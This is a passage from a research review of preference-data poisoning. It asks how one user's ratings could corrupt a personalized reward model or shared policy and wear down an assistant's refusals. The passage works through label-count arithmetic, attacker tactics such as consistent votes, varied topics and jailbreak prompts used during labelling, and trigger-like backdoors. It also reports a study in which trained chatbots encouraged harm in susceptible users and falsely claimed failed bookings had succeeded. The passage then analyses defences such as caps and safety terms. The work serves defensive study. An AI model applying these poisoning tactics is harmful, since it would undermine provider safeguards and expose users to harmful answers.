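On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices, and the new method predicted about 67%. The entire improvement came from the shared weights. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The result was the same without the penalty on deviations, and also among the 141 users who gave at least 200 labels. In both datasets, the reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than the reward fitted to another user chosen at random.

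Eldagla and colleagues then froze the shared part and fitted deviations for 60 new users:

| Labels from the new user | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal labels never helped, and the small losses at 5 and 10 labels suggest that the model was fitting noise. This is somewhat encouraging for an adversary, because even five labels with nothing useful in them moved the model's predictions a little.

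A result like this could mean the method cannot detect personal preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some concepts and disliked others. Users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single shared reward predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a user's own reward predicted 91%.

They also planted a preference in the PRISM data. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. For every pair of answers, they took the difference between the two embeddings and replaced its component along one chosen direction with a signal of fixed strength. One group of users preferred more of this signal and the other preferred less. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 0.54 to 0.83. The result was the same whether the direction was random or stood for a recognizable quality such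 as confidence or fluency, and making the signal eight times stronger barely improved it.

Fifteen labels can be enough to teach this model a strong, consistent preference, while up to 50 ordinary labels taught it nothing reliable about the person. Eldagla and colleagues caution that the original data may still contain weaker preferences, or preferences their method can't represent. They used only one underlying reward model.

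Their findings also make the volunteers' 67% harder to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues compared personalized answers with default answers, but not with answers personalized for someone else. Part of the improvement could have come from tastes that most of the volunteers shared. But their system chose its questions to be informative, which the people who collected PRISM did not do, so individual tastes may have been easier to detect.

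The pretrained reward model's scoring direction was clearly aligned with a direction for safety, but the shared direction learned from users' choices was not reliably aligned with it. A personal reward model fitted on top of such choices might start with a smaller margin in favor of safe answers than the pretrained model had. This evidence is weak, because the safety direction was almost identical to one for "values", the directions depended on which language model had written the example texts, and the pretrained and shared directions ranked answers fairly similarly.

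### Are adversarial labels easier to learn?

A determined adversary may have an advantage over an honest user because the adversary's labels are more consistent. Someone who always votes for compliance follows one rule without exception, as a simulated user does. An honest person may want a short answer on Monday and a long one on Tuesday, or have to choose between two answers they like about equally.

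The toy model supports this. If a person votes against their usual preference in a fraction e of comparisons, the stray votes cancel some of the others, and with no other labels the number needed for a tie rises to

n = 2Lm / (1 − 2e)

With m = 2 and L = 1, someone who always votes for compliance needs four labels, someone who does so three times out of four needs eight, and someone who does so three times out of five needs 20.

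A bug in the code for LoRe, Bose and colleagues' method, shows how quickly a model can learn a perfectly consistent cue. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored preferred answers as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the preferred answer from its punctuation, and accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. When the team gave both answers the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model. The team writes that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates the bug affected the published accuracies.

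The planted preference in PRISM only approximates an adversary's labels. Eldagla and colleagues changed the representations of the answers as well as the preference, so every pair contained a clear difference in exactly the right direction, whereas a user can only choose a label. If the policy's two answers are both refusals, or differ mainly in length, the pair contains no useful difference for consistent votes to reward.

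Refusal may well be one of the clearest differences between two answers, since reward models often respond to it strongly and a refusal seldom looks like a full answer. Labels that consistently favour compliance are probably easier to learn than typical honest labels, as long as the user sees pairs in which one answer complies and the other doesn't. The advantage comes from the consistency of the labels and the contrast between the answers, not from the user's malice.

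An adversary might do even better by varying the subjects of the requests. Differences in topic or wording would tend to cancel out across the pairs, so that only refusal would always distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Honest users have little reason to organize their votes this way.

### One user's votes in a shared model

The number of adversarial labels can matter more than their share of the data, even when other people's labels are present. Hillel and colleagues simulated a user of a shared system who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. They mixed this user's votes with ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy directly on the mixture, mostly with KTO, so they used no reward model.

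One set of experiments measured how often the policy chose a false financial headline over a true statement when it had to pick one. It chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned labels among 10,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned labels, and adding clean ones made little difference.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned labels all push in the same direction, while most clean labels concern other matters and don't cancel them. In the toy model's terms, the dataset contained 10,000 honest labels, but h was close to zero. A single user could plausibly give a hundred labels.

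The results are much weaker when the model has to write its own answer. The table keeps the two kinds of test apart:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned labels | Total labels | Forced choice between two options | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 200 | 2,000 | Up from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 200 | 2,000 | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
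| Insecure code | 200 | 2,000 | 53% | 60% |

When Hillel and colleagues raised the number of poisoned labels to 2,000 out of 5,000, the policy's open-ended answers about the invented animal and the false news still did not change. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned labels out of 10,000, 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted claim. A number of poisoned labels that produces alarming results on a multiple-choice test may therefore have no visible effect on what users read.

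Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to make it contradict what it has learned. If that is right, weakening refusals may be more like the coding attack than the invented-animal attack, because a model that refuses a request is often able to answer it. Their experiments did not test refusals, so this is a guess.

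The training method also seems to matter. With DPO, the same 200 labels produced the planted answer in 11% of forced choices and 5% of open-ended answers. The effect on forced choices is several times smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable. The attack barely changed scores on a short test of general knowledge.

Souly and colleagues reported a related pattern in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). As Hillel and colleagues summarize it, the success of poisoning depended on the absolute number of malicious examples, not their proportion of the training data. A larger dataset would then offer less protection than its size suggests. The finding agrees with the toy model if the additional clean data rarely address the behaviour under attack. The number needed still varies by target, since Hillel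 and colleagues needed 100 labels for one effect and found 2,000 insufficient for another.

### The experiment that would settle the number

None of these studies trained a personal reward model on one person's adversarial labels and measured refusals before and after. Shenfeld, Barreto, Cai and their colleagues studied cooperative users, and Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences for qualities such as fluency. Hillel and colleagues came closest to studying a real adversary, but in a model that all users share. The four labels in the toy model and the 15 in the planted-preference experiment are therefore not estimates of how many labels would defeat a real system's refusals.

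A direct test would take little computing time. Once Eldagla and colleagues had computed the embeddings, each fit took about three minutes on an ordinary processor. A researcher could simulate one user who always votes for compliance, fit the personal weights after 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 labels, and record how often the reward model still ranks a refusal above a harmful answer on requests the user never labelled. Repeating this with needless-refusal labels alone would show whether votes about harmless questions carry over to forbidden ones.

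The test would need two comparison groups: honest users who give the same number of labels, to measure how much the ranking moves in normal use, and rewards fitted to other people, to check whether any change is specific to that user's reward. The answer pairs should come from a finished assistant, because ready-made pairs that always include a compliant answer would make the attack look easier than it is.

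## From a changed reward to changed answers

Even if that experiment showed a reward model ranking harmful answers above refusals, the assistant might keep refusing. A reward model only scores answers, so its preference for harmful ones can matter only if the policy writes them. Rando and Tramèr's policies stayed safe until about 5% of the labels were poisoned, although the reward model already preferred harmful answers at lower poisoning rates. The effect of a corrupted reward depends largely on how often the policy complied with harmful requests before the corruption and on how the system applies the reward.

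### How far a reward can move a policy

When developers train a policy with a penalty for departing from the reference model, the best possible result has a simple form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give it as

adapted probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to one. It is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them. Suppose every compliant answer has one score and every refusal another. The odds of complying are the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing, and their natural logarithm changes as follows:

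log-odds after = log-odds before + (score of compliance − score of refusal) / β

If a reference model complies with a forbidden request once in 1,000 times, its odds of complying are 1 to 999 and its log-odds are about −6.9. For the adapted policy to comply half the time, the log-odds have to rise to 0, so compliance must outscore refusal by 0.69 if β is 0.1 and by 6.9 if β is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a mild preference is enough at the smaller β, since a lead of 0.69 corresponds to a predicted probability of two in three that the person prefers compliance. The lead of 6.9 needed at the larger β corresponds to a probability of 999 in 1,000.

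The toy model in the previous section gave compliance a lead of 0.90 after ten labels and 2.95 after a hundred. The table applies those leads to two reference models, one that complies 1 time in 1,000 and one that complies 1 time in 5.

| Lead of compliance | β | Compliance rate, starting from 0.1% | Compliance rate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.25% | 38% |
| 2.95 | 1 | 1.9% | 83% |
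| 0.90 | 0.1 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 2.95 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When β is 1, the first policy still refuses 98% of the time after a hundred unopposed adversarial labels, even though its reward model is thoroughly corrupted.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. In a system that mixes basis reward functions, larger user weights therefore act like a smaller penalty. Consistent labels tend to produce larger weights, which is another way a single-minded rater could have more influence than an honest one.

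The formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of about 2.1 would be enough to make an answer common even if the reference model gives it once in a billion times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate way of reaching the optimum, and PPO learns from answers the policy has sampled. If the policy complies once in 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples contain no compliant answer, leaving none for the reward model to score. The formula therefore probably overstates the attacker's chances against firm refusals.

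### Reranking finished answers

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy alone and needs a different calculation. Suppose the reward model is so corrupted that it puts any compliant answer above any refusal. The system then returns a compliant answer whenever at least one of the N samples complies. If the policy complies with probability p, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a policy complies 0.1% of the time, drawing 16 samples yields at least one compliant answer 1.6% of the time. That chance rises to 15% if the policy complies 1% of the time, and to 97% if it complies 20% of the time. Reranking N samples can raise the compliance rate by at most a factor of N, however badly the labels have distorted the reward. With the 0.1% policy, the system would have to draw 693 samples per request to get a compliant answer half the time.

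Reranking is more sensitive than training in another respect: it uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10. In the toy model, four labels produced a tie between compliance and refusal, and a fifth gives compliance a lead of about 0.22. That lead raises the odds of complying by about a quarter for a policy trained at β = 1, but it makes a reranker choose the compliant answer over the refusal every time. A few labels can therefore do all the damage that reranking allows, though that damage is limited because a reranker can only choose among answers the policy generates.

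Guided generation, which steers the text as the policy writes it, has no such simple cap because it can raise the chance of each successive word instead of choosing among complete answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and guided generation separately. In the guided tests, with a language model standing in for the users, the personalized answers beat the default ones 76.7% of the time after five labels per user and 80.2% after ten. Instructions that the users had written for themselves achieved 61.9%. A few labels can evidently change an answer considerably without changing the policy. However, the researchers measured how well the answers suited each user's preferences and did not report how often the policy refused.

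Both calculations imply that a corrupted reward model can overturn borderline refusals much more easily than firm ones. A policy might refuse a question about lock-picking four times out of five and a request for a nerve agent 999 times out of 1,000. The same corrupted reward model, reranking 16 samples, would nearly always get an answer to the first request and hardly ever to the second. Caveats are probably even easier to remove, because a policy that usually warns about a drug dose will sometimes leave the warning out. The nurse's ratings could therefore remove a necessary warning long before anyone's ratings obtained instructions for a weapon.

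### A user can rate only what the policy writes

The policy's compliance rate also limits the labels a user can give. A pair of answers to a forbidden request can train the reward model to prefer compliance only if one answer complies and the other refuses. If the policy complies 0.1% of the time, about one pair in 500 meets this condition, so a user would have to look at about 5,000 pairs to give ten such labels. If it complies 20% of the time, nearly one pair in three does, and the user would need only about 31 pairs.

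When a user can only rate answers, a high refusal rate protects the policy because the user has hardly anything to reward. Giving the policy helpful answers to imitate removes this limit. Wang and colleagues did this in *Safety Offset Learning*, and they weakened refusals most when the policy had initially refused most of the training requests.

Users can partly get around the limit. Labels on needless refusals don't require a forbidden answer and might still corrupt the ranking on forbidden requests, but the policy would have to write a compliant answer before the reward could favour it. A user could raise the compliance rate with a clever prompt while collecting labels. A system that chooses its own questions may even help. To learn a user's weights quickly, Shenfeld and colleagues steer the policy to write two answers that lie far apart in the direction where the weights are least certain.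 If that direction separated compliance from refusal, the system would steer the policy towards the contrast that an adversarial rater needs.

Repeated rounds of rating and updating could loosen the limit further, depending on which model is the reference. Suppose compliance leads by 0.90 in reward, β is 1, and the policy starts by complying 0.1% of the time. If the reference model stays fixed, the compliance rate stops at 0.25%, however often the provider retrains on that reward. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, the odds multiply by about 2.5 every round, and the rate reaches 3.5% after four rounds and 57% after eight. As the rate rises, the user also sees more compliant answers to reward, which makes the later rounds easier.

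### Evidence from repeated training on ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested repeated rounds of this kind. They started with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already safety-trained, and used four types of simulated conversation. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and liked answers that encouraged it. In the others, they asked whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted help with a booking that always failed. A language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the policy with KTO, and then collected new conversations from the updated policy.

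The starting model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the conversations about risky choices. New behaviour could come only from randomness in its own answers, and its safety training often opposed the behaviour that received the highest ratings. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The therapist encouraged violence and drug use and sometimes told users how to carry out a theft, while the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

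Small steps seem to have made this possible. A therapy chatbot that gently questions a gambling habit will sometimes be a little more indulgent by chance, and if users prefer that answer, the next round of training starts from a more indulgent policy. In a test that supports this account, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the therapy and political conversations, the policy still learned to produce harmful answers consistently, although it had trained only on borderline ones that the filter let through. A user might therefore move a policy towards forbidden answers without ever seeing one, by always preferring the more permissive of two acceptable answers.

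It is less clear that the same steps lead from refusal to compliance. Encouragement comes in degrees, but few answers are only slightly more compliant than a flat refusal to give instructions for a weapon. A policy might move from refusing to offering general background and then to giving details, but the study did not test requests that the starting model firmly refused. The raters were also language models with consistent preferences, whose ratings all rewarded bad behaviour in these experiments. The results are good evidence that repeated rounds can move a policy's answers well beyond those it first wrote, but weaker evidence about firm refusals.

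### A policy that treats some users differently

Even without a personal reward model, a shared policy might learn from ratings to behave differently with different people if the prompt contains something that identifies the user. Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy conversations by dividing the users into two groups. Susceptible users rewarded answers that encouraged their harmful urges, and the others rewarded sound advice. Every prompt included a short description of the user, and the descriptions of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent.

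The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while still giving the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. At 2%, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, presumably because nothing in the tests indicated a susceptible user.

The description did not have to say anything about character. In further experiments, where half the users were susceptible, the team tried other cues:

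- When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, the policy learned to treat them differently, and did so faster than when the description mentioned gullibility.
- When there was no description and the users' opening messages gave little away, the policy had difficulty telling them apart after one message but none after two.
- When the opening messages were identical, the policy had to judge from the user's reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

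If a favourite colour switches on harmful behaviour, it works like a backdoor trigger, even though nobody planted it. Williams and colleagues point out that personalization and backdoors can become indistinguishable in this way. They suggest that users could deliberately or accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only for someone with their own profile, for instance when the assistant has a memory of the user. They also expect the effects to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, since the model would not need a cue to distinguish users, but they did not test this.

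This would let an adversarial rater attack even products that have no personal reward model. The main obstacle is the number of labels, because one person supplies far fewer ratings than the two per cent of a simulated population whose ratings all push the model in the same direction. A rare personal detail could still help, for the same reason that a trigger does. Nobody seems to have measured how many ratings one user would need.

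Later cases are only partly comparable. OpenAI did not report that the flattering version of GPT-4o targeted particular users, and Hillel and colleagues did not try to confine the planted behaviour to the user who voted for it.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish a general shift in a model's answers from a response to the user's identity. The experiment trains a single adapter on equal numbers of preferences from simulated Democrats and Republicans, with the user's party stated in each prompt, then compares the model's answers with and without that statement. It covers three base models of up to 20 billion parameters. Each was trained only once, so the results can show ways a model might adapt but not stable differences between models.

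### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

When a system trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, the policy doesn't have to discover a harmful answer, because the pairs already contain one. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO, and compared this with the 4% or more that earlier work had needed with PPO. They used Rando and Tramèr's data and the same kind of attack, reversing the labels on prompts that contained a trigger, so 0.5% was again about 212 labels.

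They trained adapters for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models and tested them on 200 prompts. A clean reward model scored the answers with and without the trigger, and GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows GPT-4's ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

| Poisoning rate | Labels reversed at random | Labels reversed by selection |
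|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% figure holds only for selected labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a clean policy and selected the pairs on which it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. Reversing 0.5% of the labels at random had no visible effect, and about 4% had to be reversed at random to match the selected 0.5%. That is close to the threshold for PPO, so much of the apparent difference between DPO and PPO comes from the choice of labels. Selection still seems to matter more with DPO, since Rando and Tramèr gained nothing by choosing the pairs with the largest difference in reward. The number of training passes also matters. After two passes, the selected 0.5% gave a rating of only 2.09, against 1.99 for the random labels.

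An ordinary user could not make this selection because it requires the full dataset and a trained policy. The most influential pairs also varied between models, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two.

Attacks without a trigger were far harder. In tests on Mistral, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse about 25% of the labels, chosen selectively, to get the same effect as reversing 50% at random. They call that rate impractical in the real world, but it would be practical for someone rating answers for a personal model.

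Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared DPO and PPO directly on newer models, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They first trained each model on ordinary instructions and 4,500 examples of refusals. Then they reversed labels at random on prompts with a trigger, trained the policy with DPO or with a reward model and PPO, and counted how often the triggered policy complied with harmful requests. The smallest Qwen model, when trained with DPO, complied 92.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1.5% and every time at 2%, but with PPO it hardly ever complied, even at 5%.

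They also poisoned the earlier stage by replacing some refusals with harmful answers to triggered prompts. This alone worked well until clean DPO or PPO suppressed the behaviour. When they poisoned 2% of the refusal examples and up to 5% of the reward model's labels, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models, though the smallest Qwen still resisted it.

These results fit the idea that a reward can strengthen only answers the policy already produces. A policy that has learned to refuse gives PPO few harmful answers to reward, so a corrupted reward model has little effect. Once earlier training has made harmful answers common, the corrupted reward can preserve them. The refusal examples may also explain why a poisoning rate of 5% failed under PPO here but worked in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, although the two studies differed in other ways.

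DPO's advantage to the attacker depends on where the answers come from. In both studies they came from an existing dataset that contained plenty of harmful text. A user who rates an assistant's own answers sees mostly refusals, and DPO can't reinforce a compliant answer when neither answer in the pair complies. Other results are also evidence against a general rule that DPO is the more vulnerable method. Hillel and colleagues planted less with DPO than with KTO, and in Nika and colleagues' theory, DPO is relatively harder to poison when the target is far from the reference model.

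A DPO-trained policy can learn the attacker's preference and still not write answers that match it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs favoured answers that were negative about AI. After training, two models ranked the attacker's answer higher in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts Pythia wrote such answers 30% of the time and Qwen 7%. Models evidently learn to rank such answers higher more easily than they learn to write them, as Hillel and colleagues also found. Results vary with the task, though. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which used slightly altered images to poison image-and-text models, reports high success rates with as little as 2% of the preference data poisoned, and larger models were not consistently safer.

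### A reward with no model of its own

DPO also changes what a provider can inspect. With a separate reward model, a provider can score test pairs before the labels have affected any answers, and can discard the reward model if it ranks harmful answers above refusals. DPO has no such intermediate stage. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum so that the policy itself defines the reward:

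r(x, y) = β × log(adapted probability of y / reference probability of y) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when answers are compared. That leaves an implied reward of β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. If training has raised a policy's compliance rate from 1 in 1,000 to one half, and β is 0.1, the implied reward for compliance is 0.69 higher than for refusal, as in the earlier example.

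The same arithmetic may explain why a small β is risky in DPO. DPO weights each label by the probability that the implied reward gives to the opposite choice. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every label has a weight of one half, however firmly the policy refuses. If the policy initially refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and training reduces this to half the time, a label for compliance then has a weight of 0.33 if β is 0.1, but only 0.001 if β is 1. With the smaller β, the labels keep reducing refusals well after the policy has stopped refusing reliably. In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, policies trained with a lower β were also easier to poison. Their main experiments used a β of 0.1, as did Williams and colleagues for KTO.

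A provider that keeps the reference model can still calculate the implied reward for any answer. But this only measures how much the policy has already changed, and a high implied reward doesn't mean that the answer is common. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely may still appear only once in 10,000 samples. To learn what a user will receive, the provider has to sample the adapted policy's answers, including answers to requests that the user has never rated.

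## Limits that one person's labels cannot move

A provider can sample an adapted policy's answers to detect that a person's labels have weakened its refusals, but only after this has happened. A better design would prevent any set of labels from weakening them. The usual methods for learning from bad labels don't provide this, because they rely on bad labels being a minority. The designs that might work keep part of the reward outside the user's control, but each also has drawbacks for honest users.

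### Defences that need an honest majority

A robust learning method is meant to produce the same model from partly bad labels as from clean ones. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) calls a training objective robust if reversing a share ε of the labels leaves the learned parameters almost unchanged. When one adversarial rater supplies every label, ε is 1, and there is no clean dataset whose parameters the method could recover.

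The method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) shows what goes wrong. It gives each label its own correction, δ, inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(preferred answer wins) = logistic(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + δ)

The method assumes that most corrections are zero, because errors and biases affect only a fraction of the labels. Suppose 40 labels favour compliance and 10,000 honest labels on the same kind of comparison favour refusal. Correcting the 40 labels fits the data better than changing the reward, which would contradict the other 10,000. But if the 40 labels are the whole dataset, a single change in the score of refusals fits all of them, so the corrections stay at zero and the method detects no problem.

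Removing outliers can make the personal reward model worse. If a person gives 45 adversarial labels and 5 honest ones, a filter that discards the worst-fitting 10% of labels will probably discard the honest ones.

Noise-tolerant losses depend on a known error rate. The one in rDPO, which did little better than plain DPO in PoisonBench, combines the loss on each label as given with the loss on the same label reversed:

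corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss as given − ε × loss if reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the formula undoes the average effect of random errors. At ε = 0.5, its denominator is zero and the labels carry no information. At ε = 1, it reverses every label, which would be the right response to a rater who always votes against the provider's rules. But the provider would have to know that the rater was doing this, and it cannot learn that from the labels.

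Random errors are also a much milder problem than adversarial labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated label errors that were unrelated to the content of the answers. With normally distributed features, plain DPO still learned the right direction, and the robust methods could improve only the scale and calibration of the scores. An adversarial rater chooses labels based on content, which changes the direction. The simulations also used a validation set of correctly labeled comparisons (20% of the total), which a single dishonest rater doesn't provide.

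A provider can supply its own honest labels on forbidden requests, since the right answer depends on its rules and not on the user's taste. But a determined rater can outvote them. Under the earlier threshold, n = h + 2Lm, the rater needs one more label for each label the provider adds.

### A certificate for a small share of bad labels

Some defences come with a proof. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on the damage that any attacker within a stated budget can do to a model that learns continuously from feedback. The attacker sees the model's parameters after every update and can tailor the next poisoned example to them, but each new example is poisoned only with a fixed probability ε and otherwise comes from honest data.

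Their simplest case, estimating an average, shows why this budget matters. The model moves its estimate a small step towards each new value. If the attacker always sends the same value, the estimate settles on average at

(1 − ε) × honest average + ε × attacker's value

If the honest average is 0 and an attacker can report values up to 1, a budget of 5% shifts the estimate by at most 0.05. A budget of 100% can shift it by up to 1, and the honest average no longer affects the estimate.

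Bose, Lessard and colleagues tested reward learning on HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They converted each prompt and answer into numbers with BERT, an older language model, kept the 30 directions along which the data varied most, and trained a linear reward model on them. They used the certificate, which limits the model's long-run average loss, to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters, and found that poorly chosen settings left the model vulnerable.

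They state budgets of 1% to 5% for their image-classification tests, and they searched for settings in the reward test in a similar way. In the image tests, three kinds of simulated attack always did less damage than the certified limit. These results are sound for a large population with a few dishonest members, which is the situation Bose, Lessard and colleagues describe. They have little bearing on one person who supplies all the labels. The reward test also measured helpfulness and correctness, not refusals.

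One part of the proof still holds at a budget of 100%. The penalty shrinks the parameters a little at every update, so whatever the labels are, the length of the parameter vector stays below 1/σ, where σ is the strength of the penalty. The strongest penalty in the image tests was 0.06, which gives a limit of about 17, while training aims for a score of only 1. A limit this loose would not preserve the ranking of refusal over compliance, but it shows that a design can bound the effect of labels even when nobody knows whether they are honest.

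### Weights that cannot go below zero

LoRe limits the personal reward more tightly. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so the personal reward is always a weighted average of the basis reward functions. The difference between any two answers' scores therefore lies between the smallest and largest differences given by the individual basis functions.

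Suppose three basis functions score refusing a forbidden request above complying with it by 3, 1 and −0.5, so the third scores compliance higher. With equal weights, refusal leads by 1.17. A person can move all the weight to the third function, which puts compliance ahead by 0.5, but they can't reverse the first function to make it reward compliance. If the third function had also scored refusal higher, even by 0.2, no labels could have put compliance ahead.

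A provider can therefore check each basis function on a set of forbidden requests before any user arrives. If every function ranks the refusal higher on a given pair, the guarantee holds on that pair for every new user. It doesn't automatically extend to requests outside the set.

Because the weights sum to one, a rater also can't inflate the reward by giving more labels. In the example, the reward for complying never exceeds the reward for refusing by more than 0.5. If a policy initially complies 0.1% of the time, training with that difference would raise the rate only to about 0.16% at β = 1, but to about 13% at β = 0.1. With the same difference, a system that reranks finished answers would choose a compliant answer whenever the policy wrote one.

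The basis is the weak point, because Bose and colleagues learn its functions from people's preferences without requiring any function to favour refusals. Many people prefer compliance, and if some of the original raters did, one of the functions may have learned that preference. LoRe's released code includes an optional penalty that pulls the basis towards the pretrained reward model. This might keep every function favouring refusals, but it would also make the functions more alike. But Eldagla and colleagues found that the code took the penalty's direction from an unrelated internal layer, so a provider relying on the penalty for safety would have been pulling the basis in an arbitrary direction.

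Non-negative weights cannot represent an honest user's taste when it is the opposite of one basis function and no other function expresses it. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users with conflicting preferences. With a single basis function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, no better than guessing, while a method that allows negative weights predicted 89.0%. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8%, because the second can point the opposite way from the first. But if a basis contains both a direction and its reverse, non-negative weights no longer prevent an adversary from reversing that direction.

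### A stronger pull towards the population

A provider can also penalize differences between a personal reward and everyone else's. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which learns individual tastes in generated images, splits each user's weights into a shared part and a penalized personal deviation, much as Eldagla and colleagues do for text. A new user's reward therefore starts close to the population's and moves away as evidence accumulates.

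The penalty (L/2)d² from the toy model is equivalent to assuming that personal deviations follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1/L. With L = 1, overturning a margin of 2 requires a deviation of at least two standard deviations, which about one honest person in 44 would have in that direction. The training method therefore treats an adversary as a person with fairly unusual tastes. With L = 100, the required deviation is 20 standard deviations, which almost no honest person would have, but 400 unopposed labels are still enough for a tie, so the stronger penalty only delays the result.

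The delay has no upper limit because the loss adds up all the labels while the penalty stays the same. A provider could average the loss over a person's labels instead. Without honest labels, the toy model's optimum then lies where

P(refusal preferred) = L × d

and no number of labels can put compliance ahead if L is greater than 1/(2m). With m = 2 and L = 0.5, the labels raise the score of compliance by about 1.3, and refusal keeps a lead of about 0.7 whether the person rates one pair or a million.

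This is an inference from the toy model, and the protection has gaps. If the two answers differ twice as much in the property that the labels change, L has to exceed 1 instead of 0.25. Averaging also removes the reason for starting cautiously, because a single accidental click moves the reward as far as a thousand considered ratings, and an honest person can't gain more influence by giving more evidence.

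Honest users lose more from a strong pull when their preferences really do differ. The Community Alignment users would have lost nothing measurable, since their personal deviations did not improve predictions. Users had more to lose in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues. With fewer than ten answers from each user, personalized rewards scored 10–15% higher than a shared reward on AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones.

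Barreto and colleagues give a general reason to expect some loss. Choosing an answer after learning who the user is never does worse, on average, than choosing one answer for everybody. In Gârbacea's example of direct and careful answers, the best single choice satisfies only the majority, while a system that knows each person's preference can satisfy everyone. A stronger pull moves that system back towards the single choice.

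### A cap on the personal part

A cap separates the two things that the pull combines. The provider lets people's labels change the reward freely within a fixed range, and adds a safety term, a part of the reward that scores safety and that the user's labels cannot change:

total reward = safety term + personal part, with the personal part kept within limits

Suppose the safety term scores refusing a forbidden request 2 points above complying, and the personal part can shift the margin between two answers by at most 1.5. Even the most extreme ratings leave refusal ahead by 0.5. No number of labels can reverse the order, so the provider doesn't need to know whether the person is honest, mistaken or malicious.

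The provider can cap the personal score's effect on the margin between two answers at 1.5 by keeping each answer's personal score between −0.75 and 0.75. Limiting the user weights alone isn't enough, because a small weight on a basis function with a very large score can still shift the margin by more than 1.5. The provider has to limit the product of the weight and the score.

A rater can still change the policy's behaviour without reversing the order. If a policy initially complies 20% of the time, training at β = 1 on the safety term alone reduces the rate to about 3%, but a rater who uses the whole cap brings it back to about 13%. At β = 0.1, even the worst rater leaves it at about 0.2%. A small β therefore helps here, although it was dangerous when labels could reverse the order. Reranking benefits even more, because with 16 samples from this policy, the system would return a forbidden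 answer only if all 16 complied, which would practically never happen.

Repeated training is also less of a threat. If each adapted policy becomes the next reference model, a reward that still favours refusal makes compliance rarer in every round.

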